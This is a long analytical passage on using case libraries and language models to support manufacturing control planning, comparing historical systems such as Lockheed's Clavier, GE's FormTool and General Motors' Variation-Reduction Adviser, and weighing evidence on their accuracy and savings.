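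If the trial lasts one month and complaints take three months to arrive, sampling will be added to the library before the external rate rises, and the next planner with a similar press will get a recommendation to sample. The opposite error is also possible. A plant that switches from sampling to full measurement will see its internal rate rise from 0.002% to 0.4% and may conclude that full measurement failed.

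Targets for Cp and Cpk offer little protection because both indices describe the press, and measuring more or fewer crimps doesn't change the press unless somebody uses the measurements to adjust it. A high Cpk after the trial is a good sign for the process, but it doesn't show how many bad crimps the plan would catch.

Dividing the number of bad crimps by the number inspected removes most of the distortion. Full measurement gives 200 out of 50,000 and sampling gives 1 out of 250, both 0.4%. However, one bad crimp in 250 is compatible with true rates from about 0.01% to 2.2%, so the plant learns little from a month of sampling. Occasionally checking every crimp in a randomly chosen batch would give a better estimate of what sampling misses. The plant could also wait for the complaints before storing the case.

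The other problem is that a plan may meet its targets without having caused the improvement. A new crimping tool or a better batch of terminals may have arrived during the trial. The improvement may also be due to chance, because plants tend to review their plans after a bad month. Suppose each of 50 presses produces 20 bad crimps a month on average, with random variation, and the plant detects them all. In a typical month, about one press will produce 30 or more by chance. The planner changes the plan for that press and sets a target of no more than 25. Even if the change does nothing, the press has an 89% chance of meeting the target the next month, in which case the ineffective plan enters the library.

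People learn from experience in a similarly lopsided way. In *Data in context*, a review of psychological research relevant to production, Müller, Kessler and colleagues (2021) note that people repeat choices that went well at first. An operator who once caught a fault early by checking a machine's cooling will tend to check it again. If the first check doesn't help, the operator may never find out that cooling matters. A case library could lead everyone who uses it to repeat checks that happened to work at first for one planner.

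As a safeguard, a plant with several similar presses can change the plan on half of them, chosen at random, and compare the results over the same month. This is too much effort for every crimp, but it may be worthwhile for a plan that the program is about to recommend throughout the plant. For the rest, the planner could note what else changed during the trial, so that the next user at least knows about the new tool.

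### Other ways to combine cases and criteria

The 2020 system keeps its two methods separate, so the manual ranking doesn't use the library. In automatic mode, the program bases its recommendation on the nearest case alone. If that case used sampling, the program recommends sampling, even if the next three cases are almost as near and all used full measurement.

*Combining Multi-Criteria Analysis with CBR for Medical Decision Support* (Mansoul and Atmani, 2017) addresses the same difficulty in medicine, where several similar past cases may point to different therapies. Its method collects these therapies and uses several criteria to choose among them. A planner could likewise retrieve the five nearest cases and rank only the scenarios they contain. If they contain two scenarios, ranking them on three criteria takes 3 comparisons, instead of the 18 needed for four scenarios. However, this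 approach will never recommend a better scenario that nobody has tried.

Criteria can also help select the cases. *An application of multi-criteria decision aids models for Case-Based Reasoning* (Armaghan and Renaud, 2012) uses two methods from the ELECTRE family to retrieve cases and illustrates them with wire-forming machines. In an ELECTRE method, one option outranks another if it is at least as good on criteria that together carry enough weight, and not far worse on any criterion.

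Suppose a planner applies this to cases A and B, giving equal weight to closeness to the target on each of the four numbers. Case B is at least as close as case A on Cp, Cpk and the external rate, which make up 75% of the weight, so it outranks case A if the planner requires 70%. But if the planner also vetoes any case whose internal rate is more than 3 percentage points from the target, case B no longer outranks case A. Case A doesn't outrank case B either, because the numbers on which it is at least as close make up only half the weight, so the planner would see both cases.

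ELECTRE suits this problem better than a sum of distances because a perfect match on Cp can't make up for a large gap in the internal rate, and switching from fractions to percentages doesn't change the result as long as the planner also converts the veto. The choices of 70% and 3 points are still debatable, and Armaghan and Renaud included a robustness analysis.

Some scenarios shouldn't be ranked at all. IDEA, a program for routine engineering design described in *Providing Design Assistance*, first uses constraints to limit the possible designs and then builds new ones from past cases. Constraints in control planning could include the customer's rules for critical features. A planning program would then never recommend occasional sampling alone for an airbag crimp, however many past cases used it.

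Albert Angehrn and Soumitra Dutta took the opposite approach, using past cases to help people make their own multi-criteria choices. They published this work as *Integrating Case-Based Reasoning in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (1992) and *Case-Based Decision Support* (1998). Dutta and colleagues describe the resulting program, which stores how each person reached a decision and the person's comments on the steps.

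As an adviser, the program compares the current problem with past ones and displays questions such as "Why don't you consider X as a relevant criterion?" The user can ignore the question, ask for the reason or open the past case. As a storyteller, the program replays an earlier decision step by step, sometimes one made in a different context. For example, it might show that a user named Peter added safety as a criterion and gave it high importance.

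For the crimp, such an adviser might point out that another planner added the terminal supplier's record as a criterion after a batch split. The current planner would still have to decide how much this matters. Because there is no finished plan to accept, a commission error is probably less likely than in the automatic mode, although a planner could still copy someone else's weights without thinking. The approach also takes more work, because users had to write the comments themselves, and a planner with thirty features to get through may leave them blank.

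Two simpler additions could be modelled on other programs in the same article. In Battle Planner, a military program, users enter a situation and their own plan, look at similar past battles, and revise the plan until they learn nothing more from the cases. A control planner could likewise propose sampling and then see what happened when others used it. This would help expose weaknesses in the proposal, but only if the library included failures. CAL, a program for product managers, detects when users keep repeating the same steps without making progress. A similar monitor in the manual mode could detect when a planner keeps changing the pairwise comparisons until a favourite scenario wins.

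### How to test the two modes

Oukhay and colleagues report no tests with users, no acceptance rates and no comparison of the manual and automatic modes. We therefore don't know whether planners would reject bad recommendations, or whether copying a past scenario gives better plans than ranking the options from scratch.

Research on judgement gives some support to the automatic mode. Müller and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which formulas were on average 10% more accurate than people at combining information. But a formula needs the right data, and operators can notice some conditions that no sensor measures. A planner who has heard the press make an odd noise has a good reason to reject a recommendation based on last month's Cpk.

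The review also reports that people prefer rules when they know how the evidence relates to the outcome, and rely on remembered examples when such knowledge is hard to get. If planners use the library this way, they will use it most for the processes they understand least, where they are also least likely to notice that a past case doesn't fit.

A plant could start with an inexpensive test on its own records. It would hide the scenario in each stored case in turn, let the program recommend one from the remaining cases, and count how often the recommendation matches the hidden scenario. Repeating the test with different units and weights would show how much these choices affect the results. However, a match only means that the program reproduces what past planners chose, including their mistakes.

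A comparison with users would be more informative. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from software testing. The study compared how a single language model agent and a group of agents looked for the causes of failed tests at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment. Practitioners rated the reports on correctness, usefulness and trustworthiness, among other things, and the researchers recorded cost, time and consistency. The practitioners did not consistently rate either design higher, and the single agent was faster and cheaper. The study covered only two failures, so it could easily have missed a difference in quality.

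For control plans, planners could work through the same past situations in both modes, and the plant could compare their choices with what it later learned about escaped defects. Planners' ratings alone wouldn't be enough, because a planner may trust a bad recommendation. The test would also need to include some wrong recommendations, because otherwise a planner who accepted every recommendation would get a perfect score.

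## Lockheed and GE Plastics, where recommendations were tested before use

Oukhay and colleagues reported no tests with users, but by then two American manufacturers had relied on case libraries daily for years. Lockheed's Clavier recommended which aircraft parts to cure together in an oven, and GE Plastics' FormTool recommended pigment recipes for coloured plastic. Both programs gave people a way to check a recommendation before the plant used it, which makes them useful comparisons for control planning even though neither chose inspections.

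### Why Lockheed turned to past cases

Lockheed's plant in Sunnyvale, California, made parts from layers of graphite and fibreglass. Technicians spent two to seven days fitting the layers onto a mould by hand, then hardened the part in an autoclave, a large pressurized oven. The plant had two autoclaves and each cure took six to eight hours, so operators had to cure several parts at once.

All the parts in a load had to heat up at about the same rate. The hottest and coolest parts could differ by at most 30°F (17°C) early in the cure and 20°F (11°C) later. If a part went outside these limits, the plant had to issue a discrepancy report, inspect the part for flaws and scrap it if the cure had damaged it.

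Moving a mould by just one or two feet could cause this, because the front of the oven was warmer than the back and each mould changed the flow of air to those behind it. One successful load had a large, slow-heating mould at the front and three small, fast-heating ones behind it. The combination looked bad but worked because the warm position sped up the large mould, which also shielded the small ones from the hot air.

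Lockheed first tried to calculate which loads would work. According to Watson's lecture slides, *Case-Based Reasoning 5*, finite element analysis failed. This technique divides an object into small pieces and calculates how heat moves between them. Clavier's developers thought heat models could work for a plant that cured one part at a time, but that interactions between parts made them too difficult and expensive at Sunnyvale.

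Rules didn't work either, because the operators could explain a mould's position only by referring to a particular load they had cured before. The developers also considered machine learning, but had records of only a few dozen loads. *Fielded applications of case-based reasoning* (Cheetham and Watson, 2006) describes the case library as Lockheed's last resort.

The operators already worked this way on paper. To plan a load, they looked through their log books for a similar past load, and those log books supplied Clavier's first cases.

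Each case recorded the part numbers, approximate shapes, positions and oven settings. Cheetham and Watson point out that it left out seemingly vital information such as the resin chemistry. This probably did little harm because people can infer a good deal about the material from a part number, and the cases came from the same two ovens. Leaving out the material is riskier in the 2020 system because its four numbers identify neither the part nor the press.

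A load that worked in one autoclave could fail in another, even when the two were the same size and had similar airflow. Operators therefore marked each load as valid or invalid for each autoclave separately. A plant with two crimping presses of the same model might likewise need to mark each control plan as valid or invalid for each press.

### How Clavier chose and criticized loads

Lockheed put a first version of Clavier into use in November 1989, and operators used the program every day from September 1990. It compared the parts waiting for the oven with past loads and ranked those loads by how many needed parts they contained, how few unneeded parts they contained, and how well their parts cured together.

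Suppose ten parts are waiting. One past load has six moulds, five of which match waiting parts, and another has four moulds that all match. The first would produce one more of the needed parts, but the operator would have to deal with the sixth mould.

If the library contained an exact match, Clavier selected it. Otherwise, according to Watson, the first version replaced the unmatched parts by itself. The engineers disliked this, so in the next version they made the substitutions and the program checked the result.

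Clavier compared the changed load with similar valid and invalid ones. If it predicted success, it gave instructions for arranging the moulds. If the new load resembled an invalid one, it suggested similar loads that had worked. When failure seemed very likely, it suggested dividing the parts among several valid loads, which took more oven time but put fewer parts at risk.

Clavier was now acting as what Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, calls an expert critiquing system. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, considers such systems suitable when complete knowledge is impractical to program or when users don't want to give up the decision. Both conditions applied at Lockheed. Nobody could write down what made a load good, but a program could detect when a new load resembled a bad one.

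In *CBR in Context*, Leake (1996) calls Clavier a classic example of a system that supports people with past cases while they keep final control. However, the operator started from a past load that Clavier showed, and Clavier then checked the operator's changes against the same library of loads. If the library contained no past loads with a certain mould, both the suggestion and the criticism could be wrong for the same reason.

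New moulds were a problem even for the expert operators, who couldn't predict which other moulds a new one would go with until they had tried several combinations in the oven. A person deciding without a recommendation would therefore have had the same difficulty, though an expert would at least have known that the load was an experiment.

The criticism also depended on records of failures. The 2020 system stores only satisfactory cases, so it couldn't warn a planner that a proposed control scenario resembled one that had let bad crimps through.

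### Why a valid load could become invalid

Clavier's operators sometimes changed a load from valid to invalid even though nothing had gone wrong with it. A load could stay within the temperature limits but come uncomfortably close to them, and whether the operators accepted that risk depended on the alternatives.

Suppose the parts in one load differ in temperature by 19°F when the limit is 20°F. The operators use this load because they have nothing better. They later find a similar arrangement in which the parts differ by 12°F, so they add it to the library and mark the old load as invalid.

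This is sensible, but "invalid" now covers both loads that ruined parts and loads that worked but were riskier than necessary. An operator who gets a warning would want to know which kind the new load resembles. Clavier's cases had room for written comments, which could explain the difference. A library of control plans could store the measured result, such as the number of bad crimps that escaped, separately from the judgement about whether to use the plan again. Planners could then withdraw an outdated plan without recording it as a failure.

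### What Lockheed gained

Inspecting a part after a discrepancy cost $1,000. Scrapping it cost another $2,000 on average, and between $20,000 and $50,000 for some parts, so the same warning was worth more for some loads than for others. Suppose a part has a 10% chance of straying outside the limits, and the plant scraps half of the parts that do. The expected loss for an average part is 0.10 × ($1,000 + 0.5 × $2,000) = $200. For a $50,000 part it is $2,600, which would justify much more extra oven time.

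The developers reported that discrepancy reports due to incompatible loads had almost disappeared, saving thousands of dollars a month. Watson's slides quote the developers as putting the savings at "hundreds thousands of dollars", but the quotation in Cheetham and Watson has only "thousands". The smaller figure is far more plausible, because saving even $200,000 a month would mean preventing the loss of about 67 average parts a month in a plant that ran two or three loads a day.

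The smaller figure also suggests that the operators were already fairly good at their job. Saving $9,000 a month, for example, means avoiding nine inspections in which every part was sound, or three scrapped parts of average cost.

*Case-Based Reasoning: A Review* (Watson and Marir, 1994) reports that the library grew from 20 to more than 150 successful layouts, and that Clavier retrieved or adapted a successful one 90% of the time. The other 10% probably includes occasions when the library had nothing suitable and the operators had to work out a new load. If it were all failed cures, the plant would have had six to nine failed loads a month, which is hard to reconcile with the near disappearance of discrepancy reports. A planner needs to know both how often a library has an answer and how often that answer is right.

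Clavier's developers reported these results, and there was no control group. Operators chose every load with the program, so nobody knows how many discrepancies they would have had without it during the same months. The operators may also have improved with practice. If there had been several discrepancies a month, chance alone would be unlikely to explain why they nearly disappeared, but the cause could have been the recommendations, the criticism or better records.

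The developers thought Clavier's most popular feature was probably printing drawings of the loads, which operators needed for their records and had previously made by hand. An operator could therefore have used Clavier every day while paying little attention to its advice. The developers gave no figures on how often operators changed or rejected a recommended load.

### How FormTool ranked past recipes

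GE Plastics matched colours for customers free of charge. A customer sent in a colour sample, and the company found a recipe for plastic to match. *Case-Based Reasoning at General Electric* (Cheetham, Varma and Goebel, 2001) reports that over 40 colorants were available and that a typical recipe used four or five. Choosing 5 from 40 gives 658,008 combinations, not counting the different amounts of each colorant.

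Commercial software could calculate how much of each colorant to use, but a person called a colour matcher first had to narrow down the colorants. Matchers started by comparing the customer's sample with about 2,000 plastic chips in a filing cabinet. They picked the closest and looked up its recipe on a card in another cabinet. If the colour wasn't close enough, they adjusted the amounts, made a new chip and tried again.

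Cheetham, one of FormTool's developers, describes in *Tenth Anniversary of the Plastics Color Formulation Tool* how the program took over much of this work from 1994. A spectrophotometer measures how much light the customer's sample reflects at 31 points across the visible spectrum, and the program compares these values with those of past colours.

The closest colour match may still be a poor choice. Two pieces of plastic can match in daylight but not under a fluorescent lamp. A recipe may also contain an expensive red when a cheaper one would do. The pigment has to hide the plastic's own colour and block enough light, and the colour shouldn't change when the plastic is moulded at a different temperature.

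FormTool puts these criteria on one scale with fuzzy preference functions, which turn a measured difference into a score between 0 and 1. In Cheetham's example, a difference of 1 unit is excellent (0.95), 2 units is good (0.75), 3 is fair (0.25) and 4 is poor (0). The score changes gradually between these points, so a tiny change in a measurement can't drop a recipe's score from good to fair. Each criterion has its own function, which the developers based on discussions with experts and on past matches.

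The program then combines the scores using weights. Here are two invented recipes:

| | Recipe P | Recipe Q |
|---|---|---|
| Colour match | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Cost | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Amount of pigment | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Opacity | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With equal weights, recipe P scores 0.73 and recipe Q scores 0.85, so the program would start from Q, the cheaper recipe. If colour match has a weight of 0.7 and the other criteria 0.1 each, P scores higher, with 0.86 to Q's 0.79.

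In the 2020 system, criteria such as cost and risk appear only in the manual mode. FormTool uses such criteria to rank the cases. It also avoids the unit problem in the 2020 distance formula, because a cost gets the same score in cents per pound or dollars per tonne as long as someone converts the scoring function too. Engineers could likewise decide what difference in Cpk or internal nonconformity rate counts as excellent, good, fair or poor, but they would still have to choose the weights.

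One weakness of a weighted sum is that a low cost can make up for a mediocre colour. This did limited harm at GE because the matcher would see the colour before anyone used the recipe. A planner can't see beforehand the bad crimps that a cheap control scenario would miss.

### From a past recipe to a plastic chip

The matcher first looks at the plastic sample from the retrieved case. If the sample isn't good enough for the customer, FormTool adapts the recipe by repeatedly changing the amounts of pigment, predicting the new colour and scoring the result.

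The predictions use Kubelka-Munk theory, which relates colour to how much light a material absorbs and scatters. Each pigment contributes to both in proportion to its amount. In the simplest version, for opaque materials, the relationship at each wavelength is

K/S = (1 − R)² / 2R

where K is absorption, S is scattering and R is the share of light reflected. If a plastic reflects 50% of the light at some wavelength, K/S is 0.25. Doubling the absorption raises K/S to 0.50, and the reflected share falls to 38%. A matcher who expected it to halve to 25% would be well off. The same pigment also changes the other wavelengths, so it is useful to have a program try many small adjustments.

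The theory is only an approximation, so the matcher makes a small plastic chip from the adapted recipe and compares it with the customer's sample. If they don't match, the matcher can change the amounts, let the program change them or start again from another past recipe. Once the colour is right, FormTool stores the recipe if it differs enough from those already in the library.

The 2020 system has no step like the computed adaptation. Adding one would require predicting how the change would affect the number of bad crimps that escape. This is a standard calculation for simple sampling plans if the nonconformity rate is known, but it is much harder for faults that come in bursts, such as those from a bad batch of terminals.

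### What GE gained

The average number of test chips per match fell from 4.2 to 2.7. If matchers accepted the last chip in each match, the average number they rejected fell from 3.2 to 1.7, so they were not accepting everything the program gave them.

Cheetham puts the saving at 4.5 hours per match, or about 3 hours for each chip avoided. At 5,000 matches a year, this comes to 22,500 hours. The time from a customer's request to a finished recipe fell by two thirds from an average of two weeks.

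Some of this improvement may have had other causes. GE's sites matched colours in different ways, and the company had to standardize their procedures before it could introduce FormTool. This change alone might have saved some chips.

In the most informative test, in 1994, the developers used FormTool to find new recipes for 100 colours that GE was already producing, and 64 of the new recipes were cheaper. GE switched to those 64 and calculated its savings by multiplying the difference in cost by the amount of plastic it made. The savings came to $200,000 in the first year, then rose to $1.2 million in 1995 and $1.5 million the year after. The first version of FormTool had cost $300,000 to develop, which the savings covered within two years.

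For later years, Cheetham estimates an average of $2.4 million a year. This estimate is less certain because a colour that FormTool matched from the start had no older recipe to compare it with.

The test of 100 colours compares old and new recipes for the same product, which is better than comparing different years. But FormTool was searching for cheaper recipes, while the original matchers may have been under more pressure to finish quickly. An experienced matcher asked to revisit the same colours and cut costs might also have found some of the savings. GE didn't report such a comparison, so the test shows that the old recipes were often too expensive, but not how much of the saving required the program.

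Cheetham also credits FormTool and other measures with helping to save a plant in Parkersburg, West Virginia, that GE had planned to close. The plant employed about 100 people and had been losing more than $1 million a year. Colorant savings of that size could plausibly have made a difference, but Cheetham doesn't separate their effect from that of the other measures.

Clavier and FormTool are also unusually successful examples. Cheetham and Watson's review describes milestones in the commercial use of case-based reasoning, so it can't show how many plants built a library and then abandoned it.

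### When a mistake becomes visible

At GE, a bad recommendation usually wasted a few hours and a small piece of plastic. The matchers could compare the chip with the customer's sample, so they didn't have to decide how far to trust the program. Automation bias is much less likely here than when a screen displays only a recipe and a score.

At Lockheed, the proper test of a recommendation was the cure itself, which put several parts at risk, each of which had taken days to prepare. Clavier's criticism came before the cure, but it was only a prediction. A mistake in a control plan can take even longer to discover, because complaints may arrive months later.

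Testing a recommendation before use catches only the mistakes the test can detect. GE had approved the colour of all 64 expensive recipes, but checking a chip's colour doesn't show whether a cheaper pigment would have looked the same.

The chip also couldn't guarantee the colour of a full production run, so GE still had to check the colour afterwards. In 1996 the company introduced LineTool, which used a modified version of FormTool to calculate which pigments to add when a batch came out wrong.

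A plant could test control plans before use with something like a colour chip. Suppose a planner is considering measuring five crimps in every thousand. The plant could first measure every crimp in a batch of 2,000, then calculate how likely the planned sample would have been to include a bad one. If 10 of the 2,000 are bad, a random sample of 10 has about a 95% chance of missing them all. The planner would learn this within a day instead of waiting for complaints.

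Sampling can also show that the average crimp height is drifting before many crimps are bad, so the planner should repeat the calculation with measurements from a day when the press drifted. To test a force sensor, the plant could make 30 bad crimps on purpose and count how many the sensor catches. Even if it catches all 30, it could still be missing almost 10% of such crimps, at 95% confidence. None of these tests would reveal a fault that hasn't occurred yet, such as split terminals from a new supplier next month.

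When a realistic test of a recommendation is impossible or too dangerous, another authority can limit how people use it. Watson and Marir describe CaseLine, a British Airways program that suggested repairs for Boeing 747-400s based on about 200 past faults. An aircraft might be on the ground for only an hour, and a wrong repair could be catastrophic. Engineers could use the suggestions to narrow their search, but they still had to follow approved procedures, with the maintenance manual as the final authority. In control planning, a customer's rules for critical features could limit the use of recommendations in the same way.

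A program can also estimate which of its recommendations are likely to be wrong. Cheetham and colleagues describe a GE program that valued houses in California from past sales and predicted whether its error would be low, medium or high. In a test, it predicted a low error for 63% of the houses, and its valuations of those were off by 5% on average. GE could send a human appraiser to houses with a high predicted error. A planning program could likewise pass a crimp to a planner without a recommendation when the nearest past cases disagree, but the plant would need reliable records of escaped defects to check the program's error predictions.

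## How past cases get written down at a shipyard, at General Motors and by language models

Lockheed's operators had log books and GE's colour matchers had recipe cards before anyone built them a program. Control planners have old control plans, but IATF 16949 doesn't require a plan to record why the team chose a check or how well it worked. Someone has to write down those details before a program can use them. An American shipyard took its cases from reports that engineers already had to file. General Motors asked engineers to write cases, got too few, and used their daily notes instead. Language models can now search such notes and draft new documents from them, so people have less to write but more to check.

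### Electric Boat's repair reports

General Dynamics' Electric Boat shipyard in Groton, Connecticut, dealt with about 35,000 nonconformances a year, according to Brown and Lewis (1991) in *A Case-Based Reasoning Solution to the Problem of Redundant Resolutions of Nonconformances*. They use "nonconformance" to mean a failure that has no standard repair, although their program also handled routine failures.

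One type of valve might be used in about a thousand fluid systems, each with its own engineers. Different engineers received, inspected, installed and tested it. An engineer who worked out how to fix an unusual fault filed a report that few colleagues saw. The next engineer with the same fault usually had to work out the fix again, unless someone in the group remembered the report.

The developers began in 1986 with if-then rules. Early results were promising, but the program couldn't handle faults that had no rule, and the experts found it harder and harder to put what they knew into rules. In the second quarter of 1990, the developers replaced the rules with a case library. They took its fields directly from the yard's existing nonconformance reports, so they didn't have to persuade anyone to write a new kind of document.

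A program that counts matching fields can pick the wrong case. Suppose a valve leaks. One stored case matches on size, pressure, location and installation date but involves a different manufacturer, and another matches only on the manufacturer. The program would pick the first case, by four matches to one. But if leaks in this type of valve depend mainly on the manufacturer, the second case is more useful. Experts at Electric Boat therefore wrote determination rules, which list the fields that matter for each problem. For a leak in a certain type of valve, the rule might list the manufacturer.

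The 2020 system compares the same four numbers for every fault. With determination rules, it could compare terminal suppliers when terminals split and tool age when the crimp height drifts. But the rules would depend on the experts who wrote them, and Brown and Lewis admit that theirs weren't always accurate.

Electric Boat's program could also adapt an old repair to a new problem. Some cases contained an equation that related the error in a valve's release pressure to quarter turns of an adjustment screw, and the program could apply it to a similar valve. Other cases listed alternatives in order of preference: repair the valve, replace it or consult the manufacturer. If the engineer had entered that repair wasn't possible, the program proposed replacing the valve.

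Sometimes the program lacked this information. In one example, a valve from a certain manufacturer had to be replaced, but the old case didn't mention the manufacturer. Everything else matched, so the program proposed a repair. The engineer knew this wouldn't work, changed the solution to "replace valve" and added the manufacturer's name to the description of the problem. The edited version then went into the library as a new case.

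That edit corrected the recommendation and also recorded the detail that had made it wrong. The 2020 system doesn't allow such edits.

The old case also stayed in the library. The program should propose a replacement if the next engineer enters the same manufacturer, because the new case then matches on one more field. If the engineer leaves that field blank, the two cases may match equally well and the program could propose a repair again. Brown and Lewis thought the program should ideally merge the two cases into a more general one, but left this for later. The correction also depended on an engineer who already knew about the valve, and a newcomer might have accepted the repair.

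Engineers had used the program on more than 200 atypical nonconformances by the time Brown and Lewis wrote. Brown and Lewis estimate that it saved $240,000 in its first year. They multiplied the cost of about 20,000 nonconformances, at 3 hours each and $40 an hour ($2.4 million), by a time saving of about 10%. Users and management estimated the 10% without a timed comparison.

If the estimate is right, much of the saving probably came from routine faults. Ten percent of 60,000 hours is 6,000 hours, which would be 30 hours for each of the 200 atypical cases, or ten times the average time spent on a nonconformance. The program contained standard repairs, so it may have saved a little time on many ordinary faults. But only about 2.5% of the yard's engineers used it, so a 10% saving across 20,000 nonconformances seems optimistic. Even if it saved $240,000 a year, the program would have needed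 just over three years to repay its $750,000 cost, which included the work on the earlier rules.

### Why General Motors' engineers wouldn't write cases

Engineers in General Motors' assembly plants solved complicated problems with the fit of body parts every day, but nobody kept a systematic record. The company's research centre set out to build them a case library called the Variation-Reduction Adviser. Morgan, Cafeo and colleagues write in *The General Motors Variation-Reduction Adviser* that the Adviser failed as a pure case-based system "for social reasons".

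The researchers first had to decide how to record a case. A technician investigating a misaligned door might measure the gap, replace a clamp, measure again and then check a robot. Another might do these things in a different order or skip some. A fixed list of fields can't show that the second measurement came after the new clamp. The first version therefore recorded each case as a sequence of observations, each a ready-made sentence with blanks to fill in. This preserved the order of events and still let the program compare cases field by field.

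The design was sensible, but users didn't think they had time to write the cases, and the company couldn't provide separate staff to write them. Users asked instead for a log in which they could choose a few categories from menus and then type freely, and the researchers added one. The log did well, but the case library never had enough cases to be useful, so the researchers built the next version around the log.

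A later article with the same main title, *The General Motors Variation-Reduction Adviser*, attributes the difference to motivation. People had no reason to write cases for future use, but they were keen to tell colleagues about a problem they were working on. A structured case might take 20 minutes to write and help a stranger next year, while a log entry might save its author a phone call at the end of the shift. The article also notes that the engineers already had a habit of sharing problems through written logs and weekly telephone conferences, which another company might lack.

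About a dozen assembly plants were using the adviser when Morgan and colleagues wrote, and each added about ten entries per shift. At that rate, a plant with two shifts and 250 working days would collect about 5,000 entries a year. At the truck plant in Silao, Mexico, one team began its morning meeting by reviewing the previous day's entries.

The engineers still wanted to find old solutions when a problem came back, and ordinary text search often missed them. Someone who searched for "panel" wouldn't find an entry that mentioned only a hood. Morgan and colleagues ruled out asking users to tag their entries or write in a controlled vocabulary, because either would have added work. Instead they built seven ontologies, which are organized lists of concepts and the relationships between them. These covered about 200 concepts, including parts, tools, defects and places in the plant, with their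 synonyms and common misspellings.

The ontologies recorded, for example, that a hood is a kind of panel and that a tailgate is part of a truck's box. A search for "panel" could then also include "hood". Similar search tools in earlier projects had found more of the relevant documents without adding many irrelevant ones. Morgan and colleagues expected the same result, but they had only a first prototype and reported no test results from the plants.

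The articles also do not show that old entries led to better repairs. Their business case valued avoided rework, warranty costs and lost sales using "best guess" estimates and some market research. The later article describes widespread daily use as more convincing than the business case. Daily use is good evidence that the log helped people communicate, but it does not show that they looked up old entries, because a team could use the log every day just to read recent ones.

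For control planning, one advantage of a log over the 2020 library is that it would include some of the failures the library leaves out, because people write entries before they know how things will turn out. For the same reason, an entry may not record the outcome. "Changed press 4 to five per thousand" is of little use unless someone later adds how many bad crimps reached the customer. A plant could link entries to complaint records by part number and date, so that nobody has to remember to add the outcome.

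### Searching notes with a language model

A language model can often connect a question about panels to an entry about a hood without anyone building an ontology first. Kernan Freire and Wang (2024) worked on a tool that answers factory operators' questions by finding relevant passages in uploaded documents and issue reports. The published study, *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools*, lists faster information retrieval among the benefits that factory users perceived. Like the 10% at Electric Boat, this is an impression rather than a measured saving.

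A model could also reduce the work that General Motors' engineers refused to do. It could use a log entry to fill in fields such as the part, the fault and the repair, which the author would then confirm. This might take a minute instead of twenty. The model couldn't supply a detail that nobody wrote down, such as the manufacturer of Electric Boat's valve, but it could prompt the author for it.

The planner should see the old entries as well as the model's answer. In the Westermo study of failed software tests, Jansson and colleagues found that practitioners valued the log evidence in a report even when they rejected the cause it proposed. A report with only the proposed cause would have been useless to them.

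A language model can also fail to use good evidence. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) gave language models the output of a specialist fault-diagnosis tool for the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. In 295 of 1,050 tests, the tool was right and the model on its own was wrong. With the tool's diagnosis added, the combined answer was still wrong in 140 of these (47%). In another 99 tests, the model was right and the tool was wrong, and the combined answer was wrong in only 15.

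The specialist tool wasn't a case library, so the percentages may not apply to one. But a model that summarizes past cases for a planner could discard a good precedent in the same way, and a planner who reads only the summary wouldn't know it existed.

### Drafting whole documents

Language models can also write a new document instead of finding an old one. *Chat-of-Thought* (Constantinides, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that drafts FMEAs for equipment such as pumps and boilers. In *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment*, another IBM team (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues) drafted FMEAs from a library of more than 700 written by experts.

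*Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes work at ABB on a program that turns a written specification into a diagram of control logic, the software that opens valves and stops pumps in an industrial plant. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (D'Souza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes producing assembly instructions from product data.

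| Study | Model | Errors | Corrections by people | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantinides and colleagues, 2025 | Not named | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Lynch and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3, Flan-UL2, Mixtral | Llama 3 missed 40% of components, and 43% of those it listed didn't match the experts' list | No figure | 4 hours per FMEA, including drafting and correction |
| Koziolek and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.4% of the main connections and 2.9% of alarm values | None during drafting, no figure for afterwards | 43 minutes per section (estimated median) |
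| D'Souza and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Newer models have replaced all those in the table, so a plant repeating these tests today would probably find fewer errors. None of the four systems drafted a control plan.

In Chat-of-Thought, several language model agents discuss and refine the draft in assigned roles, including facilitator, reliability engineer and quality engineer. Constantinides and colleagues report that human experts confirmed the system's reliability, but they don't say how many experts took part, how many entries the experts checked or how many were wrong. One agent acts as an expert validator, but its approval isn't independent evidence because it may share the other agents' mistakes.

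Lynch and colleagues tested how well models could list the parts of a machine that are likely to fail, which is an early step in an FMEA. Llama 3 found 18% of the components on the experts' lists without examples, and about 60% when it was given 15 past FMEAs. Much of the model's success therefore depended on the past FMEAs, and a plant with few good records would have gained less.

The researchers then combined five drafts made with different models and arrangements of the examples. When they kept every component that appeared in any draft, the list included 67% of the experts' components, but only 46% of its entries were right. When they kept only components that appeared in all five, 91% of the entries were right, but the list included just 31% of the experts' components. For a machine with 20 components on the experts' list, the first method would find about 13 of them and add about 16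 wrong ones. The second would find about 6 and add less than one wrong one on average.

The longer list is probably the better starting point for a safety analysis, although the shorter one looks better. It is easier for an expert to strike out 16 of 29 entries than to think of the 14 that are missing from a list of 7.

A reliability engineer with decades of experience also used the program to produce 100 new FMEAs. Each took four hours on average to generate, review and correct, compared with the several person-days such documents traditionally take. The four-hour figure comes from one engineer, and no second expert checked how many errors remained.

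### What "no human intervention" means

Koziolek and colleagues tested their program on 65 sections of specifications, and nobody had to step in while it ran. The diagrams still needed some correction. The researchers mention one missing link between a valve and its software block, two sections with incorrect connections, and 5 wrong or missing alarm values out of 173.

The diagrams may have contained other errors. Each section had up to 68 connections, but the researchers compared only the two to five that were central to the control strategy with the experts' version. They left out the rest because engineers can write that logic correctly in many different ways. This also makes it hard to review, and the researchers acknowledge that the diagrams need careful inspection.

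They estimate that this inspection would take between 19 and 115 minutes per section, with a median of 43. They based the estimate on a fixed time for each element, such as one minute per connection, rather than timing anyone. They also assume that drawing a diagram by hand takes two to three times as long as reviewing it, or 86 to 128 minutes. The program reduces this to about 5 minutes of fixing minor errors, which gives their claimed saving of 94% to 96%.

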